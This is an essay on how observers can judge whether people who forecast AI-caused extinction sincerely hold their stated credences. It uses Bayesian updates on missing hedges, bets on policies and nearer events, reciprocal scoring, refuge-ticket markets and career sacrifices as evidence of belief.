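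People who campaign in public have a better reason not to hedge, which is to keep their credibility with sceptics. A minister would probably stop listening to an adviser who said he had emptied his pension to pay for travel and a bunker. If this reason explains their behaviour, prominent campaigners should live more conventionally than worriers with no audience, which somebody could check. But eccentric finances would presumably raise a campaigner's standing with Cowen, and Nate Soares told a national magazine that he had stopped saving. Someone who hides every sign of worry also resembles the "super-spartans" imagined by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who feel pain but suppress all pain behaviour on principle. Such people are possible, but an observer cannot tell them from people who feel nothing.

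Having dependants is a weaker reason to keep saving than it seems. If AI kills everyone, it kills the children too, so a college fund is useful only in the futures where the parent's own pension would be. A parent may fear leaving a child poor much more than being poor, which is a reason to save somewhat more. But it is also a reason to store food or buy a shelter, so it doesn't easily explain why a parent would save for a pension and do neither. A spouse who thinks the danger is small is a better explanation, because couples share their finances and the worried partner may have failed to persuade the other to hedge.

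Habit explains a lot of behaviour without justifying it. Schwitzgebel describes a driver who reads that a bridge will be closed for a month, yet drives towards it on each of the next two mornings. Many workers joined a pension scheme years before they thought about AI and have not looked at their pension since. If they keep contributing out of habit, they should act differently when a new job makes them choose a contribution rate. If someone then picks the highest rate, the choice needs another explanation.

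Planning for survival is the reason for not hedging that worriers most often present as rational. In one version of the argument, people facing a 95 per cent chance that the universe will disappear overnight should plan for the other 5 per cent and keep their retirement savings. That is correct, because nobody could enjoy much extra spending before morning. But the professor expects to have up to ten years, in which he could spend the money he is saving, so planning for the 1 per cent chance of survival has a real cost. The argument justifies keeping existing savings overnight, but not making full contributions for ten years.

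### How far a missing hedge should move an observer

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure this. Call worriers sincere if they really have the credence they state, whether or not they act on it. An observer who sees some conduct should update as follows:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × P(conduct if sincere) ÷ P(conduct if insincere)

The percentages in this example are invented, since nobody has surveyed the worriers. Suppose the observer is initially 80 per cent confident that a worrier is sincere, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that 97 per cent of sincere worriers and 99 per cent of insincere ones hold no puts. On learning that this person holds none, the observer multiplies 4 by 0.97 ÷ 0.99 and gets odds of 3.92 to 1, or 79.7 per cent. The change is small because almost nobody in either group holds puts.

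Now suppose that, among people who state a 90 per cent chance of doom within ten years, 30 per cent of the sincere and 80 per cent of the insincere save fully for retirement. An observer who sees one of them do so multiplies the prior odds of sincerity, 4 to 1, by 0.3 ÷ 0.8 and gets 1.5 to 1. The observer's credence in sincerity falls substantially, from 80 to 60 per cent, but sincerity is still more likely than not. If habit were stronger and 60 per cent of sincere people went on saving, credence would fall only to 75 per cent.

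The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial credence. A critic who began with a credence of 20 per cent that the person was sincere would end at about 9 per cent after seeing the same pension. Two observers can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about how likely the person is to be sincere.

Not owning a put is stronger evidence of insincerity when a person has fewer other reasons not to own one. A wealthy options trader who predicts that AI will crash the market before it kills anyone has few such reasons. If only 60 per cent of sincere people in that position would hold no puts, learning that the trader has none lowers the observer's credence in the trader's sincerity from 80 to 71 per cent. The same applies to other hedges. Shapira, in *Living with a 50 pdoom*, says that apart from AI there is a 1 per cent chance every year that nuclear war sends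 humanity back to the Stone Age. People would survive that, so someone who believes it can't justify having no stored food by replying that nobody would remain.

Cowen's evidence is also stronger than a single case, because he has asked many people. Suppose fifty worriers are either all sincere or all insincere, and decide independently whether to buy puts. The chance that none holds puts is 0.97 multiplied by itself fifty times, or 22 per cent, if they are sincere, and 61 per cent if they are not. An observer who was 80 per cent confident that they were sincere would be 59 per cent confident after learning that none held puts. But worriers read the same essays and talk to one another. If all fifty hold no puts because they share the view that extinction would come without a crash, the fifty cases provide little more evidence than one.

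### Lying, overstating or not acting?

The pension example doesn't distinguish liars from other people who don't hold their stated credence, and it counts people with an idle belief (one they hold but don't act on) as sincere. Separating these groups shows which of the critics' three charges the pension supports. The table uses the same invented numbers and assumes that a quarter of the insincere people are lying.

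| What is true of the person who states 90 per cent | Before seeing the pension | Share who save fully | After seeing full saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believes it and saves less | 56% | None | 0% |
| Believes it but saves fully, from habit or for another reason | 24% | All | 60% |
| Has a lower credence without realising it | 15% | 80% | 30% |
| Is lying | 5% | 80% | 10% |

On these numbers, the person most likely believes the forecast but isn't acting on it, or has a separate reason to save. Learning about the pension doubles the chance that their credence is lower than they think, and also the chance that they are lying. But it doesn't help distinguish between the two, because the person would save in either case. To support a charge of lying, a critic needs evidence about what the person says in private or stands to gain. A public hedge wouldn't prove they were sincere either,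 since a rich spokesman could buy $5,000 of puts as advertising.

Telling a lower credence from an idle belief requires looking at several of a person's choices. Someone whose real credence is 0.05 should act on it consistently, saving almost as much as other people and choosing a career without much thought for AI. Someone with an idle belief is likely to act inconsistently. They may have given up a good job to work on AI safety but still pay the maximum into a pension. Chisholm insisted on distinguishing believing a proposition from acting on it, and such a career change is a reason to take that distinction seriously here. The career change is weaker evidence if the new job pays well or brings status.

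A missing hedge doesn't show whether the forecast is right. Camping's followers sincerely believed a forecast that was wrong, and a doctor who warns against smoking is right even if he smokes. A listener who has followed the arguments about AI can judge them without knowing about the professor's pension, but the pension matters to one who relies on the professor's judgement instead. If his conduct suggests that his real credence is 0.05, that listener should use 0.05 instead of 0.99, but a 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is still an expected loss of 400 million lives.

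## Tests of belief that do not need a payout after extinction

People who sincerely warn of extinction would make catastrophic predictions, found think tanks, hold conferences and call for regulation, so these activities don't help to distinguish them from people who mainly want status, funding and influence. A reader of the newsletter Human Progress asked what people who warn of extinction would do differently if they mainly wanted those rewards. The reader expected the same four activities, and thought they already described much of the movement.

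A better test would offer a choice that people who expect extinction make differently from people who only say they do. It must pay out while people are alive to use the money, and the choice must depend only on how probable the person thinks extinction is. The second condition has proved much harder to meet.

### Betting on policies that might save people

Simon Lermen doubts that either side has a coherent reason to bet on extinction directly. In 2026 he suggested that worriers instead bet that protective policies will be adopted, such as an American moratorium on new data centres before 2030, a federal AI safety law, or an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China. Worriers should accept odds on the moratorium that other people would refuse, because they would win money in a future where they expect to live longer and lose it in one they expect to be short.

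Suppose a woman thinks the moratorium has a 10 per cent chance of passing. She puts her chance of being alive to use the money at 80 per cent if it passes and 40 per cent if it doesn't. The most she will pay for a ticket that pays $1 if it passes is the price x at which

0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − x) = 0.9 × 0.4 × x

which is about 18 cents. Someone who agreed with her about the moratorium's chances but had no fear of AI would pay only 10 cents.

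This bet pays while people are alive, but the price depends on much more than how likely she thinks extinction is. Someone with no fear of AI would also pay 18 cents if they thought the moratorium had an 18 per cent chance. Someone who thought AI had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, with or without a moratorium, would pay 10 cents, the same as a person who wasn't worried at all. The extra 8 cents reflects how much the woman thinks the policy would help, and worried people disagree about that. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that a temporary moratorium would hardly slow AI, and that the campaign could tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments and make more important laws harder to pass. A person who believes this has no reason to pay extra for the ticket, however frightened they are.

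Lermen was thinking of money that people spend on themselves. One reader replied that money meant for reducing the risk may do the most good after a decent law passes or a good one narrowly fails. Excellent laws would leave little to fix, and money can't help much if nothing comes close to passing. The reader admitted that it would be hard to tell which side of a given bet to take. A donor who expects the moratorium to fail narrowly and need a second campaign might sensibly bet against it.

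Another reader pointed out that such bets distort the market's forecast of whether the policy will pass. If enough worriers paid 18 cents, a minister looking at the price would think the moratorium had an 18 per cent chance, even though every trader thought it had 10. If traders with no fear of AI had enough money to push the price back to 10 cents, the forecast would be right again, but the price would no longer reflect the worriers' fear. A $100 bet also locks up money that could have gone to the campaign, and it gives whoever takes the other side a reason to oppose the policy, since they win the $100 if it fails.

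### Betting on nearer events

Critics could also ask worriers to bet on events that should come before extinction if their account of AI is right. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* makes a similar suggestion for disasters in general, proposing markets in survivable events such as laboratory accidents or conventional wars between nuclear powers. These events happen repeatedly, so people who underestimate the risk lose money as often as people who overestimate it. In a market on extinction itself, someone who underestimates the danger would keep winning until everyone died.

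The winner of a bet on an event expected before extinction can spend the money, and for many such events a dollar is worth about as much to the bettor whether or not the event happens. These bets therefore reveal credences about the earlier events fairly well, but they don't directly reveal credences about extinction. Suppose a man says there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036, and that this could happen only after AI systems have learned to run a research laboratory without people. He must then think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that they will learn to do so by 2036. If he expects this to happen years before extinction, but will pay only 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when it does, he probably doesn't hold the credence he states.

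Paying 60 cents would not show that he holds the belief, because someone who expects AI to run laboratories and cure cancer would pay that too. Some proposed bets concern outcomes even further from extinction. One person who answered Lermen offered to bet that deaths from AI would exceed 0.001 per 100,000 people by 2050, which is 80 deaths in a population of eight billion.

People who expect an AI catastrophe and people who don't may disagree little about nearer events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, about half of them experts on various threats to humanity and half "superforecasters", who had made unusually accurate predictions in the past. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future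 but not about the next few years. If two people expect the same things to happen by 2030, no bet that settles by 2030 can show which of them expects extinction.

Success in short-term bets is also weak evidence that someone is right about extinction. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known, and AI had generally advanced faster than participants expected. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, while experts had given 8.6 per cent. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was.

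### Tsakas's proxy method

Tsakas proposes that when the worth of money depends on the outcome, people bet instead on something related to the outcome, called a proxy. One example is the woman whose insurance choices could not reveal how likely she thought her paralysed husband was to recover. Suppose he has joined a trial of a promising drug, with an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife knows those chances but not which one he got. She cares very much whether he recovers, but once she knows whether he has, she does not care which he took. The proxy here is the treatment he got.

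She now makes two sets of bets on whether he took the drug. One set counts only if he recovers, and the other only if he stays paralysed. A dollar may be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, but within each set it is worth the same whether he took the drug or the placebo, so her bets reveal her credences. In Tsakas's example, she gives a 0.80 chance that he took the drug if he recovers, and a 0.40 chance if he doesn't. Let r be her credence that he will recover. Her two answers have to average out to the known 0.50:

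0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50

which makes r 0.25. If he recovers, she thinks there is a 0.20 chance that he took the placebo, so her credence that he both takes the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05. Dividing by the 0.50 chance of getting the placebo gives 0.10. The placebo does nothing, so 0.10 is also her credence that he would recover without the trial.

The method does not require a real drug trial. Tsakas's *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery but has a 50 per cent chance of being a charlatan. She then bets on whether the doctor is genuine.

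The method fails for extinction, because half of the bets would pay only after everyone was dead. Suppose a government tosses a coin to decide whether to fund a secret AI safety programme, and will announce the result in 2040. Survival replaces recovery in Tsakas's example, and the programme replaces the drug. A woman with the same credences as in that example thinks there is a 0.80 chance that the programme was funded if humanity survives, and a 0.40 chance if it doesn't. Researchers can find out the 0.80, because she would be alive to collect, but not the 0.40, because she would gain nothing by giving that answer rather than 0 or 1.

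The 0.80 alone does limit her credence in survival without the programme. The coin made funding and no funding equally likely, so an answer of 0.80 means she thinks survival is four times as likely with the programme as without it. No probability can be higher than 1, so that credence can be at most 0.25.

An answer of 0.80 would therefore show that her credence in extinction was at least 0.75. Most worried people's answers would show much less. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.2, and thinks the programme would halve it, would answer 0.53, which shows only that their credence is at least 0.11. Someone who puts it at 0.9 and thinks the programme useless would answer 0.50, which is consistent with any credence. As with Lermen's bets, the answer depends on how much the person thinks a policy would help.

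### Paying people to predict each other

Prizes for accurate forecasts have the same weakness as bets. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that experts who can collect a prize only if there is no catastrophe do best by saying the chance of one is zero.

Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by paying forecasters without waiting for the event. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The closer the prediction, the more they earn. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed should expect its median to be close to the truth, so the best prediction of that median is the forecaster's own best estimate.

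Karger and colleagues tested this on 1,284 people, who made ten forecasts on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some could win a prize for coming close to the actual outcomes, others for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest were entered in a random draw. On the main measure, those who predicted the panel were as accurate as those who predicted the outcomes, and both groups did better than the people in the draw. Lehmann points out that the panel was itself competing on the actual outcomes. So the experiment did not test what happens when two groups predict each other on a question whose answer nobody can check. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 similar methods and thought the evidence too weak to recommend any of them yet.

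In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030, including those on extinction. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent. Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates. The median was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people.

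Reciprocal scoring does not measure what a forecaster believes. Someone who puts extinction at 20 per cent but expects the other group to say 3 per cent earns the most by predicting 3. Karger and colleagues admit that forecasters won't report their own beliefs if they think the others are biased, and propose recruiting people with strong records, whom nobody would expect to be biased. That is not much help with extinction, since nobody has a record of predicting it. The tournament did ask for people's own forecasts, but the reciprocal score rewarded their predictions of other people's. Scott Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that at some point you have to trust reasonable people with good records to be honest, but a critic who doubts the worriers' honesty will not accept that.

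Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, agree that simply paying people for agreement reveals what everybody already knows rather than what each person believes. In their alternative, people make forecasts one after another, and the market closes at a random moment. Everyone except the last few earns money according to how far they moved the market towards the final forecast. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so the final forecast should be a good substitute for the truth. But Srinivasan and colleagues assume that everybody starts from the same probabilities and differs only in the evidence they have seen, which is less plausible for Cowen and Yudkowsky than for people guessing the weight of an ox.

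The tournament produced one small piece of evidence that the participants most worried about AI were sincere. Karger and colleagues found that they overestimated how worried the other participants were. People often assume that others share their beliefs, so we would expect people who really are afraid to make this mistake. Someone only pretending to be afraid would have no reason to make it, unless they spent most of their time among worriers.

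### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson proposed refuge tickets so that speculators could trade something that keeps its value almost until the end of the world. He imagined a shelter hidden in a mine and stocked with years of food. Each ticket would be valid for a particular period, and if a disaster struck during that period, the staff would seal the doors with the ticket holders inside. The ticket price should rise whenever people become more afraid of a disaster that the shelter could survive.

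Ticket prices would also rise if people became richer or interest rates changed. In Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore adds a cheap hotel next to each refuge, equally spartan but with no protection. Wealth and interest rates should affect both ticket prices similarly, so the number of hotel tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket would measure their fear.

Suppose a week in the hotel costs $1,000 and a week in the refuge costs $1,500, so the protection costs $500. Someone who would value a place inside at $5 million if disaster struck should pay that only if they think the chance of needing it that week is at least 1 in 10,000. If they value it at only $1 million, the chance has to be at least 1 in 2,000. The price therefore depends on how much people want to survive as well as on how likely they think disaster is. Hanson also suggests tickets that are valid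 only if the government adopts a certain policy, which can be compared with tickets valid only if it rejects the policy. If the first kind costs less relative to hotel tickets, traders presumably think the policy makes disaster less likely.

Buyers might doubt that the staff would let them in. Hanson replies that prices would still be useful as long as there was a substantial chance that the staff would honour the tickets.

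The scheme cannot measure fear of a catastrophe that no refuge would survive. If AI would kill the people in the mine as surely as the people in the hotel, the refuge ticket is worth no more than the hotel ticket, however likely the buyer thinks extinction is. In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts more generally that speculative markets would not price in extinction, because it destroys all assets and investors. A buyer who thought the refuge would work in one AI catastrophe out of ten would pay only for protection in that one. So the tickets could show how worried people are about engineered pandemics, but probably not how worried they are about a superintelligence that hunts down survivors.

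### What people give up now

People who cannot bet on extinction can still put time and effort into preventing it, as Strange Loop Canon notes. Suppose an engineer leaves a job that pays $400,000 a year for one at an AI safety charity that pays $150,000. Giving up $250,000 a year would be an expensive way to keep up a pretence, so her move is decent evidence that she takes the danger seriously, and nobody has to pay her anything after extinction. But the move doesn't show whether her credence is 0.01 or 0.5, because even 0.01 could be reason enough to take the job if she cares about strangers and thinks her work will help.

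Donations have the same weakness, because someone can give a large sum without thinking that extinction is likely. Organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different global catastrophes. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although their median estimate of extinction from AI was 0.38 per cent. They may have thought that work on AI was short of money. The question was hypothetical, but someone donating real money could reason the same way.

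Career changes and donations can also have motives unrelated to AI. Some AI safety jobs pay well, and a researcher who moves from a university to a safety team at an AI company may double their income. Others bring status, for example through invitations to advise governments. Community may matter most, because people like to do what their friends admire. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the finding that about 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts may still be sincere, since people who fear AI have good reason to seek out others who do. But a pay cut is stronger evidence of belief when the person lost friends over it than when all their friends work in the field, and a donation is stronger evidence if the donor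 kept it secret.

Refusing a job at an AI company is hard to interpret because the same fear can lead people to opposite choices. One worried engineer might turn the job down to avoid speeding up a dangerous technology. Another might accept it because she thinks the company will build the technology anyway and needs careful people. Someone else might refuse for an unrelated reason, such as disliking the company's politics.

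Giving up shares can be more revealing. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander and others, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let former employees keep theirs. He wanted to be free to speak, which someone with a fairly low credence in extinction might also want. But when people cannot sell their shares for years, giving them up costs a sincere pessimist less than it costs a pretender. Suppose the shares will be worth $1 million in ten years if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, they are worth about $100,000 to someone with a credence of 0.9 in extinction by then, and the full million to someone who only claims to have that credence.

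An employer or a researcher could turn this into a test by offering people $300,000 now or $1 million in ten years. Again ignoring interest, someone who cared only about the money should take the $300,000 if their credence in extinction within that time is above 0.7. Like the choice that researchers gave Harold Camping's followers, this offer pays believers before they expect the end. Few people have enough savings to spend $300,000 now and still wait for the million. Most worriers have credences well below 0.7, so the test would miss them unless the immediate sum were larger. Some people would also take the cash because they needed to buy a house. A researcher could allow for that by making the same offer to similar people who aren't worried about AI, but paying a hundred people in each group would cost at least $60 million.
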